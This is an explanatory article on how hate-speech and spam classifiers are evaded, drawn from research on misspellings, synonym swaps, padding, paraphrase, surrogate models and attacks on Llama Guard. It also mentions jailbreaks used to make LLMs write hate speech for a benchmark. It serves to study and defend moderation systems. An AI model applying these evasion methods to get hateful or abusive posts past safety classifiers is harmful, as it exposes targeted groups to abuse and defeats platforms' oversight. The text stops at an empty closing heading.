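# Deploying text classifiers for hate-speech detection and similar tasks when adversaries can evade them

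## What do text classifiers do in moderation, and what changes when people try to fool them?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category, such as hateful or not hateful, usually by giving it a score. Social networks, email providers and newspapers with comment sections use classifiers because their users write far more than any staff could read. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) trace the practice from spam filters and keyword blacklists, through Facebook's first public account of using AI against extremist content in 2017, to the pandemic of 2020, when platforms suddenly had fewer human moderators and more posts. Relying on automation seemed like an emergency measure at the time, but it has since become normal practice.

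Hate speech, one of the categories platforms most want to find, has no agreed definition. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) defines it as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that aims to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. The paper distinguishes this from offensive language, which may contain the same words without that purpose, as when people quote song lyrics, swear at video games, or use among themselves a word that would be a slur from an outsider. Conversely, implicit hate conveys a hateful meaning without slurs or openly abusive words.

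Some people want to keep posting text that breaks the rules. They can evade a classifier by changing the text so that the classifier allows it but readers still understand what it means.

### One post through the pipeline

Suppose someone writes a comment on Facebook that demeans a religious minority. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether the comment is hate speech. A separate enforcement system then determines whether to delete the comment, demote it so that fewer people see it, send it to a human review team, or do nothing.

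A moderation system treats a text as a violation when its score reaches a set threshold. A platform can set several thresholds for different actions. In a hypothetical example, it might delete posts that score 0.95 or higher, queue those from 0.70 up to 0.95 for review, and leave the rest alone. Moving a threshold changes what happens to millions of posts without changing the model. Meta acknowledges that enforcement that is too aggressive removes millions of permitted posts, while enforcement that is not aggressive enough leaves violating ones up.

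Meta ranks posts in the review queue by how much harm they could do, how fast people are sharing them and how likely they are to break the rules, so a nasty comment under a little-read post may wait behind a viral post that arrived later. The reviewer's decision then becomes training data for the model.

Users can still challenge the classifier's decision. If the platform removed the comment, its author can appeal. Appeals correct false positives, which are permitted texts that the classifier flags as violations. If the comment scored too low for any action, a reader can report it, although a machine may also review the report. Reports correct violations the classifier missed, but only if someone who objects to the post sees it, which may not happen in a group whose members all share the sentiment.

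### Four kinds of classifier

The crudest classifier is a keyword list, which flags any text containing a listed term. Davidson and colleagues collected about 25,000 tweets that each contained a term from Hatebase, a crowd-sourced lexicon of hate speech, and had at least three people label each tweet. By majority vote, only 5% of the tweets were labelled hate speech and 76% merely offensive. If a platform had used that list to delete hate speech, about 95% of its deletions would have been mistakes, and it would still have missed every hateful post that used none of the listed terms.

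Fine-tuned language encoders do better. An encoder such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a neural network that has already learned from a lot of ordinary text how words are used in context. Engineers then train it further on examples people have labelled as violating or permitted. The resulting model is small and inexpensive enough to run on every post, and it can distinguish two uses of the same word, at least when the labelled examples included both.

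A site without its own engineers can send text to a hosted scoring service, where another company's classifier scores it. Google's Perspective API, which is now closing, is the best-known example. These services are also convenient for evaders, because anyone who can open an account can score drafts privately before posting them.

The newest kind is the LLM moderator, a large language model that is given a written policy and asked whether a text breaks it. When the policy changes, the platform can edit the instructions instead of collecting thousands of new labels. Meta has already replaced roughly half of its human review requests with language models, according to a Financial Times story summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to cover the languages of 98% of people online, up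 from about 80 languages, and to better understand slang, emoji and regional code words. But *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists sarcasm, humour and coded language among the things that LLMs handle badly.

In Meta's own tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which also reports staff complaints about lost nuance. These averages do not separate posts written to evade the system from other posts.

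### Counting the errors

A classifier can miss content it should flag or flag content it should not, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to recognise spam text messages and tested it on 558 messages it had not seen in training.

| | Flagged as spam | Passed | Total |
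|---|---|---|---|
| Actually spam | 66 | 5 | 71 |
| Actually legitimate | 2 | 485 | 487 |
| Total | 68 | 490 | 558 |

Recall is the share of the real spam that the filter caught, 66 of 71, or 93%. The miss rate is the rest, 5 of 71, or 7%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were spam, 66 of 68, or 97%. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter classified correctly, 551 of 558, or 98.7%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a filter that passed everything would have scored 87%.

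Classifiers perform worse on hate speech. Davidson and colleagues' best model, a logistic regression on word counts and similar features, reached a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.90 across all categories. For the hate category alone, precision was 0.44 and recall was 0.61, so more than half of the tweets it labelled hateful were not, and it missed about two in five hateful tweets. The overall scores were higher because most of the tweets belonged to the "offensive" category, which was easier to classify.

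Platforms tend to publish the precision of their enforcement but not the share of violations they miss. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines that measure as correct removals out of all removals. So roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. A platform could reach the same figure while missing most violations if it removed only the obvious ones. Precision also falls as violations become rarer, even if the classifier does not change.

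### When someone gains from a wrong verdict

Everything so far would hold if authors never thought about the classifier. A setting becomes security-sensitive when someone benefits from a misclassification and adapts to the system to cause one.

For an author who is indifferent to the filter, a 7% miss rate is the chance that a given spam message slips through. An author who can try again has better odds. If each rewrite had an independent 7% chance of passing, ten rewrites would give about an even chance that at least one did. Real rewrites of one message are not independent, and a skilled evader does better than guess, but an error rate measured on ordinary posts is still a poor guide to a determined author's chances. Tests with fixed disturbances have a similar limit. Hummel and colleagues applied a few such disturbances to a small set of spam messages, and none changed a verdict from spam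 to legitimate. They called this a controlled robustness check; it was not an adaptive test, in which the evader revises each attempt based on the classifier's response.

Language also changes for reasons unrelated to moderation. Slang ages, news events bring new names, and words acquire second senses. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift, and retraining on recent text largely deals with it because these changes are not a response to the retraining. Evaders, however, do change their wording in response. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out that methods for drift allow the data to change over time, but do not allow that change to depend on the classifier.

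Their paper was the first formal treatment of the problem. Research on spam at the time generally treated it as a static sorting task, a habit that Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, criticised in the same year. Dalvi and colleagues modelled it as a game between a spammer and a filter. The spammer has a message *x* and can send an altered version *x′* instead. Each alteration has a cost, and a message that gets through brings a gain. The spammer looks for the cheapest alteration that the filter will pass, and makes it only if

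cost of changing *x* into *x′* < gain from getting through.

The filter in their study was naive Bayes, then the standard choice for spam. It gives every word a weight,

weight(word) = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ],

adds up the weights together with a term for how common spam is overall, and flags the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. Words typical of spam push the sum up and words typical of ordinary mail pull it down. The amount by which a message exceeds the threshold is the gap that the spammer has to close, either by adding harmless words or by swapping incriminating ones for synonyms.

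The filter's owner can run the same calculation in reverse. For each arriving message *x′*, the improved filter asks which original spam messages a cost-minimising spammer would have turned into *x′*, and adds up their probabilities:

P(*x′* arrives | spam) = Σ P(*x* | spam), over every *x* that the spammer would send as *x′*.

A message counts as its own original if the spammer would have had no reason to disguise it, or no worthwhile way to do so. This makes a message suspicious when it looks only just innocent enough to pass.

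Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, allowing the simulated spammer up to 20 word changes per message. With the lightest of their three penalties for losing legitimate mail, the plain filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered, all 481 after the spammer added words, and 408 after synonym swaps. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 after added words and 164 after synonym swaps. False positives also fell, from two to none against added words and to one against synonym swaps. Because the spammer would hardly ever send undisguised spam, the filter could accept some legitimate messages that looked like it.

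That recovery is close to a best case. The filter was given the spammer's costs, options and strategy, and the spammer believed that the filter was still the plain one. When the two sides played repeated rounds in which the spammer added words, the contest never settled. Words used as camouflage became suspicious, so the spammer dropped them. They then came to look innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them.

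A year later, Lowd and Meek wrote in *Adversarial Learning* that it was unrealistic to assume the spammer knows the filter perfectly. They instead studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it. They found efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers, which include this kind of word-weighing filter, and demonstrated them on real spam data, so keeping such a model secret is weak protection.

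### A threat model in four parts

How well a classifier resists evasion depends on who is evading it. A threat model specifies in advance the evader's goal, what the evader knows about the classifier, what access the evader has to it, and the constraint that readers must still understand the text.

With black-box access, an evader can submit texts and see the classifier's verdict or score, but not the model itself. A score is much more useful than a yes-or-no verdict because it shows whether a change helped even when the text is still over the threshold. The query budget is the number of attempts an evader can make before the platform limits, notices or bans them.

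A lone harasser wants one particular person to read one message. He usually knows only which of his own posts the model has removed, and he may get only a few attempts before he loses his account. But he has unusual freedom in how he words the message, because he and the target share a history, and an allusion that a classifier or reviewer would miss can still hurt. However, the target can report the message and explain what it means.

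A coordinated campaign can use its many accounts to test more posts against the classifier than a single account could. Its members can compare which versions survive, and the more capable ones can train a surrogate model, a local imitation of the classifier built from its verdicts, and test posts on that. Losing a post does them little harm. But they want strangers to understand their posts, and moderators can learn any code that a wide public can learn.

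A commercial spammer can profit even if only one message in a hundred gets through, as long as enough recipients buy. Accounts and test messages are ordinary business expenses. Spammers are more limited than other adversaries in how much they can alter a message, because the reader has to understand an offer from a stranger and act on it. Dalvi and colleagues included this limit in their game model, noting that a spammer will not alter an email so much that it stops selling the product.

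Phishing, payment fraud, extremist recruitment and disinformation share this structure. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper on the same game, describes fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to many small ones. Hate speech is harder still because people disagree about what it is. Most recipients recognise spam, but when Davidson and colleagues had tweets labelled, a majority of labellers saw hate speech in 5% of them and all the labellers did in only 1.3%. The labellers also tended to count racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive. The law differs between countries, and platforms revise their own rules. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta rewrote its policy to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, so the same post could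 go from forbidden to permitted. Because the definition is disputed, the author of a hateful post can reword it until reviewers cannot agree, an option that spammers mostly lack.

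## Why can a reworded or misspelled post get past a classifier when people still understand it?

To state the evader's problem formally, write *f(x)* for the score that the classifier gives a text *x*, *t* for the threshold, and *h(x)* for the label that a human reader gives the text. The evader starts with a violating text that the classifier catches, so *f(x)* ≥ *t*, and looks for a new text *x′* such that

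*f(x′)* < *t* and *h(x′)* = *h(x)*.

The first condition means that the classifier passes the new text, and the second that the new text is a rewrite that keeps the original meaning. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) used an early version of this definition, which required the new text to keep the same abusive language and score much lower. This is a weaker requirement, because a post whose score falls from 0.99 to 0.90 is still flagged if the threshold is 0.80.

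Only people can test the second condition properly, and that is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often use a similarity budget instead, which limits how much of the text may change. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), for example, treats every text within a distance ε of the original as a valid candidate. But the size of a change is a poor measure of whether readers will still find the same meaning. Inserting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence, while a good paraphrase can keep the insult even if it replaces nearly every word. An experiment that relies on a budget alone therefore tests the first condition but only assumes that the second is met.

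### Why so many rewrites exist

A classifier learns any feature that helps separate the labelled examples, even if the feature has nothing to do with hate. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) compares a trained classifier with a human "oracle" and argues that the classifier is open to attack if it uses even one feature that the human does not. An evader can alter that feature to change the score without changing anything that matters to the reader. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found such features throughout standard image datasets. They called them "non-robust features" because they predict the label well but are brittle, and they mean nothing to people.

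In text, the misleading cues are often ordinary words. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) describes how Google's Perspective learned to associate words for race, religion and gender with toxicity because most of the training comments that contained them were toxic. This happened even though the labels were mostly right. *HateBench* (2025) tested eight detectors and analysed how three of them relied on particular words. Identity words were among the most influential for those three.

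LLM moderators also respond to cues of this kind. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared LLM labels on 1.25 million news comments with labels from crowd raters. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. To test whether the words themselves caused the flags, Yue and Vance used a fixed rule to replace second-person words with third-person ones, such as "you" with "they". On toxic comments that addressed someone, this lowered Haiku's flag rate from 74.0% to 65.1%. Some readers might find an insult milder when it no longer addresses its target, so this is not a clear case of evasion. Still, the flag rate fell by about nine points when the rule removed a feature that is just as common in friendly conversation.

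The number of possible rewordings also favours the evader. If a post has ten words and each has two substitutes that readers would accept, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, including the original. A classifier that flagged 99.9% of them would still miss about 59, and the evader needs only one. Hardly any of these versions will have appeared in the training data.

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, showed that the cues a model learns can depend closely on its training data. They rebuilt hate-speech models from earlier papers and tested six of them on one another's datasets. Each model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.70 and 0.86 on the kind of data it was built for, but between 0.11 and 0.51 on the other datasets. One model seemed unusually good at not flagging tweets that were merely offensive, but it had learned to associate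 unknown words with harmless text, and on average more than 40% of the words in those tweets were missing from its vocabulary.

### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A toy example shows how an unknown word can get a post past a classifier. Suppose a classifier adds up one weight per word, like the spam filter in Dalvi and colleagues' game, and flags any text that totals 3.0 or more. In an invented vocabulary, "zorp" has a weight of +3.0, "dax" +1.5 and "tove" 0, while the harmless words "lurm" and "fep" have −1.0 each. Any word the classifier does not know counts as 0.

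| Text | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| zorp dax tove | 3.0 + 1.5 + 0 = 4.5 | Flagged |
| zrop dax tove | 0 + 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 | Passed |
| zorp dax tove lurm | 4.5 − 1.0 = 3.5 | Flagged |
| zorp dax tove lurm fep | 4.5 − 2.0 = 2.5 | Passed |

A person who knows the word "zorp" will recognise "zrop", but the misspelling removes the classifier's strongest piece of evidence. In the last row, all the evidence is still there, but two harmless words bring the score below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would catch both rewrites, but it would also flag every harmless text that contains "dax" and nothing to offset it.

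The added words don't need negative weights to lower the score. If the classifier divides the total by the number of words and flags any text that averages 1.0 or more, the original text is flagged with a score of 4.5 ÷ 3 = 1.5. Adding two more copies of the neutral word "tove" lowers the score to 4.5 ÷ 5 = 0.9, so the text passes.

A different rule could flag any text that contains at least one word with a weight of 3.0 or more. Adding extra words would then no longer help a post get past the classifier, but the misspelling still would, so a platform that fixes one weakness may not fix the other.

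### What each family of changes exploits

Changing characters in a word can fool a classifier because it changes the tokens, the vocabulary units into which the program splits text. An old word-based model has one entry per word and treats every misspelling as the same unknown entry. Encoders such as BERT break an unfamiliar word into smaller known pieces, which preserves some information, but the pieces of a misspelled insult may have appeared in training mostly inside harmless words. People handle misspellings more easily. Gröndahl and colleagues cite psychological research showing that jumbled letters in the middle of a word disturb reading less than changes at its ends. Misspelling does not always fool a classifier, however. The preset changes that Hummel and colleagues made to spam messages mostly had a modest effect on the classifier's probabilities, perhaps because a typical spam message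 contains several telltale words and a few edits leave most of them intact.

Word substitution works because classifiers rely on particular words. The poster replaces the incriminating word with a synonym, a euphemism or a code word, and in algospeak a whole community settles on the replacements. The same reliance causes false positives. When Hosseini and colleagues negated nine toxic phrases, for example by saying that somebody was *not* stupid, Perspective's scores fell only from 79–91% to 65–84%. The insulting words affected the scores much more than what the sentences claimed. Nine years later, *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) still treats negation as a weakness that needs an extra layer of logic. Its rule changes the score *s* of a negated phrase to 1 − *s*, but only if *s* is above 0.5, since otherwise negating a harmless phrase would make it look toxic.

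Paraphrase exploits a classifier's reliance on phrasing that resembles its training examples, and it leaves no single altered word for a defender to look for. In one of Yue and Vance's experiments, Claude Sonnet paraphrased clearly non-toxic replies with instructions to preserve their meaning, tone and politeness. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person. Because the replies were non-toxic, the difference was in false positives, but an author of hateful text would look for the same kind of gap between equivalent wordings. Paraphrase is also riskier for the author than a misspelling, because a larger change is more likely to weaken the insult.

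Adding harmless text leaves the original message intact but exploits how the classifier combines evidence. Gröndahl and colleagues explain that classifiers decide by *prevalence*, while hate speech is a matter of *presence*. One hateful sentence makes a post hateful however much pleasant text surrounds it, but a classifier that pools evidence from the whole post picks the class with the most evidence overall. Spammers used the same method years earlier, padding their messages with innocent words.

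Extra text can also hide harmful sentences from LLMs, even though they do not simply average word weights. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences and asked which ones were harmful. Precision and recall both fell when the researchers added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed. The models' estimates of how many sentences were harmful stayed close to the true number, but the models increasingly picked the wrong sentences. The researchers assembled the lists at random, so the size of the effect in a coherent post is uncertain.

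Implicit hate, such as a post whose hateful meaning depends on an allusion or a stereotype, can score below the classifier's threshold without any alteration. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) divides implicit hate into shallow cases, which a light classifier can handle, targeted attacks, which require background knowledge, and context-dependent cases, which require reasoning about the surrounding context. Spelling correction doesn't help with any of them, because the words are ordinary and correctly spelled. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's models recognised explicit harm more reliably than implicit harm. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) likewise describes hate-speech models as brittle against implicit hate, despite the progress from word lists to transformers, the type of neural network used in BERT and today's LLMs.

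### The experiments of 2017 and 2018, and what changed

In February 2017, when Perspective was new, Hosseini and colleagues took nine toxic phrases from its demonstration website and, with only black-box access, made small changes to their spelling and punctuation. The phrases' scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. A change that disguised a word in one phrase was likely to disguise it in others, so an evader could reuse it. Random misspellings were less effective. Nine phrases altered by trial and error cannot establish a success rate, but they do show that a commercial system could fail on text that people could still read.

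Gröndahl and colleagues tested the problem more systematically the following year, using seven models. Two of them, a logistic regression and a simple neural network, took short sequences of characters as input and were trained on personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions. The other five took words as input and were trained on tweets. These were Davidson and colleagues' logistic regression, a recurrent network and three versions of a network that combined convolutional and recurrent layers. Gröndahl and colleagues applied six automatic alterations to the hateful texts and measured the F1 score on the hate class.

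| Alteration | Two character-based models | Five word-based models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43–0.76 |
| Typing errors | 0.55–0.60 | 0.23–0.40 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54–0.56 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Common words added | 0.48–0.50 | 0.04–0.64 |

Removing the spaces made the word-based models fail because the whole post became one unknown token. The character-based models could still use most of their evidence, since most character sequences inside the words stayed intact. Adding words lowered the character-based models' scores more than any other type of change did. The score of Davidson and colleagues' model, however, fell only from 0.50 to 0.48 with the added words. Most of its non-hateful training examples were offensive tweets, and common English words did not make a hateful tweet look like one of those.

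The table's comparison is imperfect because the models differed in training data as well as design. All the character-based models were trained on Wikipedia comments, which averaged 84 words, and all the word-based ones on tweets, which averaged about 20. Ten to fifty extra words dilute a tweet much more than a long comment. Word-based models' scores collapse when spaces are removed because of how the models are designed, but the training data may explain some of the other differences. Gröndahl and colleagues also ran no tests with human readers. They argued from earlier research and their own judgement that people could recover the meaning, so *h(x′)* = *h(x)* remains an assumption.

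Perspective had improved by the time Gröndahl and colleagues repeated Hosseini and colleagues' changes, and the nine phrases scored between 0.38 and 0.94, well above the earlier results. But removing the spaces and adding one friendly word brought all nine below 0.40, the score below which Perspective labelled a comment unlikely to be toxic.

Google's next design took the character-based approach further. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a transformer with no fixed vocabulary, which takes in the raw bytes of a text and learns how to group them in blocks of up to four. They tested it on English comments in which they had replaced between 10% and 50% of the letters with lookalikes or other readable substitutes. The new model outperformed every model they compared it with at each level, although all of them got worse as the share of altered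 letters grew. After further training on comments with 30% of the letters altered, it fully recovered its original performance. This shows that a model can learn a known kind of disguise, but the substitutes came at random from a fixed list, and nobody revised them in response to the model's scores.

In December 2021, Google introduced the new model for ten additional languages and initially kept the languages it already served on their existing models. The service will stop on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has declined.

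### Switching off one attention head

While these experiments changed the text and measured the score, another group of researchers changed the classifier to find out which of its internal parts the altered texts exploited. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more extensive training, each on two datasets, Jigsaw and ToxiGen. Jigsaw contains comments that people wrote online, and ToxiGen contains machine-generated statements about minority groups, many of them implicitly hateful.

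Both models process text in twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads. A head is a small component that determines how much each token's representation draws on the other tokens, and passes the result on. A program with full access to the classifiers replaced words in the texts until the predicted labels changed. The researchers kept the successful cases, so the intact classifiers got practically all of them wrong. The researchers then reran the same texts with one head's output set to zero, and repeated this for every head.

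Zeroing a single attention head in RoBERTa recovered 70.4 percentage points of accuracy on the altered Jigsaw texts, and zeroing the best head in BERT recovered 50.5 points. The text and the rest of the model stayed the same, so removing the head must have caused the improvement. The researchers chose the heads using half of the altered texts and tested them on the other half, and the results on the two halves differed by less than one point.

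But the headline figure overstates how much this recovery would help with hateful posts, because only a small minority of the altered Jigsaw texts were toxic. In most of them, the program had made a permitted comment look toxic, which is the reverse of evasion. The critical heads detect toxicity, so zeroing them pushes the classifier back towards "non-toxic". When the researchers varied the mix, zeroing two heads in RoBERTa recovered 87 points if 10% of the texts were toxic, 49 points if half were, and 10 points if 90% were. These figures fall on a nearly straight line that reaches roughly zero when all the texts are toxic. This extrapolation suggests that zeroing the heads did almost nothing for altered toxic comments, which are the ones an evader would post.

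The loss of accuracy on unaltered text followed the same pattern. Zeroing two heads lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on the natural Jigsaw test set, where 7.9% of comments were toxic. On a set with 90% toxic comments, it lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 37 points.

On ToxiGen, by contrast, the best single head recovered only about 24 points in either model. The researchers attribute this to a more distributed circuit, in which many heads contribute to the verdict and none is a bottleneck. That would fit ToxiGen's implicit statements, which spread their meaning over the sentence, whereas an overt insult provides one strong cue. Extending the figures to a wholly toxic set in the same way gives a recovery of about 14 points for BERT and 40 for RoBERTa, so the gains here were not confined to permitted texts. Retraining on altered text still worked better than zeroing two heads. For BERT, accuracy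 on altered text was 45% with retraining and 29% with zeroing, and for RoBERTa it was 59% and 30%.

The researchers then tested Llama Guard 2, Meta's LLM-based safety classifier, which has 8 billion parameters and 1,024 heads. They used only ToxiGen because Llama Guard's policy categories do not cover the ordinary rudeness in Jigsaw. Texts altered to fool BERT or RoBERTa seldom fooled Llama Guard. But when the program had access to Llama Guard's internals, it fooled the classifier on 80.5% of 2,000 texts. Zeroing one head near the input raised accuracy on successfully altered texts from 3.3% to 40.6%. The ten heads most important for ordinary detection were all in the middle layers, and none was among the ten that the altered texts exploited most. This suggests that a repair might leave normal detection intact, but the researchers did not measure whether zeroing heads reduced accuracy on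 unaltered text.

The benefits also varied with the group a text was about. On ToxiGen, zeroing two heads helped most with texts about Native Americans, recovering 41 points in BERT and 43 in RoBERTa. It helped least with texts about Chinese people, where the recovery was as low as 9.8 points, and with texts about people with mental or physical disabilities. On Jigsaw, by contrast, BERT recovered every altered comment about intellectual disability and did better than average on those about mental illness, although several groups, including intellectual disability, had fewer than 30 comments. Because the figures combine toxic and harmless texts, a low recovery could mean either that the classifier still missed toxic texts about a group or that it still flagged harmless ones.

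## How often does evasion succeed in controlled tests of hate-speech classifiers?

Early experiments showed that small changes could fool a classifier. But one tested only nine altered phrases, too few for a reliable rate, and Gröndahl and colleagues' larger test did not check whether readers would still find the altered texts hateful. *HateBench* addressed both problems. It measured the attack success rate, the share of attempted rewrites that the classifier lets through, for Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate, an open model trained on tweets. Its researchers also read a sample of the rewrites to check that they were still hateful. In 2026 another team repeated the experiment and found a flaw in the choice of texts.

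### The texts before anyone altered them

The researchers asked six LLMs to write about 34 identity groups, defined by traits such as religion, origin, gender and disability. Half of the prompts asked for negative text and half for positive or neutral text. Because most LLMs tended to refuse the negative requests, the researchers also ran every prompt inside each of two jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Two researchers labelled each of the 11,016 outputs using the United Nations' definition of hate speech, and a third joined in when they disagreed. Discarding the refusals left 7,838 texts, of which 3,641 were hateful.

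The researchers first ran eight classifiers on the unaltered LLM-written texts. F1 scores ranged from 0.73 for one version of Detoxify, an open-source model, to 0.86 for TweetHate. OpenAI's service scored 0.85 and Perspective 0.82. OpenAI's service caught 90% of the hateful texts, Perspective 87% and TweetHate 81%. All eight classifiers did worse on a comparison set of posts written by people, with F1 falling to 0.68 for Perspective and 0.63 for OpenAI's service.

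*HateBench* also reports that classifiers perform worse on text from newer LLMs. Perspective's F1 was 0.88 on texts by GPT-3.5 and 0.62 on texts by GPT-4. The drop was mostly due to false positives rather than evasion. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective wrongly flagged more than half of GPT-4's harmless texts. Perspective's published scores imply that it still caught nearly all of GPT-4's hateful texts.

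### Rewriting 120 texts

For the evasion test, the researchers drew 120 hateful texts that all three target classifiers had flagged. Five programs rewrote each text separately for each classifier, with access to the classifier's score but not its internals. Four estimate which words affect the score most and alter them until the classifier no longer flags the text. Of these four, one changes characters, one mixes character changes with synonyms, and two use only synonyms. The fifth has a small LLM paraphrase the whole text.

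The table gives the success rates, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

| Type of rewrite | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character changes | 0.78 (126) | 0.73 (100) | 0.76 (82) |
| Characters and synonyms | 0.85 (194) | 0.83 (137) | 0.78 (131) |
| Synonyms, weaker program | 0.93 (504) | 0.90 (456) | 0.88 (457) |
| Synonyms, stronger program | 0.97 (329) | 0.97 (222) | 0.98 (207) |
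| Paraphrase | 0.82 (19) | 0.94 (11) | 0.83 (17) |

Even the least successful combination of program and classifier let 73% of the texts evade detection. The stronger synonym program got about 97% of texts past each classifier while changing only about one word in nine. It needed hundreds of queries per text, most of them to find out which words mattered, while the paraphrasing program needed fewer than 20.

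Much of this success seems to depend on feedback from the classifier. The researchers also tried prompting LLMs to write hate speech that was hard to detect from the start. Some of it got past weaker classifiers such as Detoxify, but OpenAI's service and TweetHate could still catch it.

### Rewrites that were no longer hateful

A program that follows the score alone may succeed by removing the hate. Three of the researchers therefore read each program's rewrites of 30 texts. They counted a rewrite as equivalent if it still targeted the same group and was still hateful. Multiplying the success rate by the share of equivalent rewrites gives a rough estimate of how often an evader would get a usable text:

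adjusted rate = share that pass × share of those that are still equivalent.

For the stronger synonym program against Perspective, this is 0.966 × 0.733, or about 0.71. For paraphrase it is 0.824 × 0.348, or about 0.29. The same calculation for the other combinations gives these rates:

| Type of rewrite | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character changes | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
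| Characters and synonyms | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Synonyms, weaker program | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Synonyms, stronger program | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Stronger program, identity words kept | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

These adjusted rates are imprecise because the labelled samples are small. With at most 30 texts in a sample, 34.8% must be 8 out of 23. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 19% to 55%, so the adjusted paraphrase rate against Perspective could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.45. If 73.3% is 22 out of 30, the adjusted rate for the stronger synonym program is between about 0.54 and 0.83. Small differences between rows could therefore be due to chance, but paraphrase clearly lost the hateful meaning more often than the other methods.

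Most rewrites that stopped being hateful had lost the words naming the target group. Those words often influence the score strongly, so the programs tended to replace them. When the researchers barred the stronger synonym program from changing identity words, its raw success rate fell to 0.85 against Perspective, 0.96 against OpenAI's service and 0.95 against TweetHate. But between 95% and 100% of the successful rewrites were then equivalent to the originals, so the adjusted rates rose. The loss of meaning therefore came largely from how the program searched, not from a limit on what an evader can do. An evader who wants readers to know whom a post attacks has good reason to keep the target recognisable.

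An automatic similarity score would have been a poor substitute for having the researchers read the rewrites. Against TweetHate, the weaker synonym program's rewrites scored 0.89 for similarity to the originals, and the researchers found 77% of those they checked to be equivalent. The character program's rewrites scored slightly lower, at 0.87, but 81% of those checked were equivalent.

### Practising on a surrogate

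Hundreds of nearly identical submissions would be conspicuous on a real platform. An evader can avoid this by rewriting each text against a surrogate, a model trained to imitate the platform's classifier, and posting only the finished version. To test this, *HateBench* used each target classifier to label about 5,800 texts, half of them hateful, and trained surrogates based on BERT and RoBERTa on those labels. The surrogates agreed with the target classifiers at least 93% of the time on texts outside the training set.

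The stronger synonym program then rewrote the 120 texts against each surrogate. At least 95% of the rewrites fooled the surrogate, but far fewer fooled the real classifier:

| Surrogate | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| BERT | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

A surrogate can classify ordinary texts the same way as the original while relying on somewhat different words. A rewrite that exploits the surrogate's cues then leaves the original's score high. Using the surrogate's internal calculations to guide the search added less than 0.05 to any of these rates.

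The researchers did not report hand labels for these rewrites. If the share that stayed hateful was the same as in the direct test, the best rate against Perspective would fall from 0.47 to about 0.35. It might fall further, because these rewrites had a lower automatic similarity score than those in the direct test.

Training the surrogate took about 5,800 queries, while the direct method used an average of 329 per text on Perspective. The surrogate therefore saves queries only if the evader wants to post more than about 18 texts, which suits a coordinated campaign better than a lone harasser. Training it on 100 labelled texts instead of the full set takes fewer queries, but the success rate against TweetHate fell from 0.50 to 0.23.

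The test made evasion easier in one respect, because the surrogates were trained on the same collection of texts that supplied the 120 test cases. A real evader would have to assemble suitable training texts. But the collection was unrelated to the target classifiers' training data, which made evasion harder.

### Repeating the experiment

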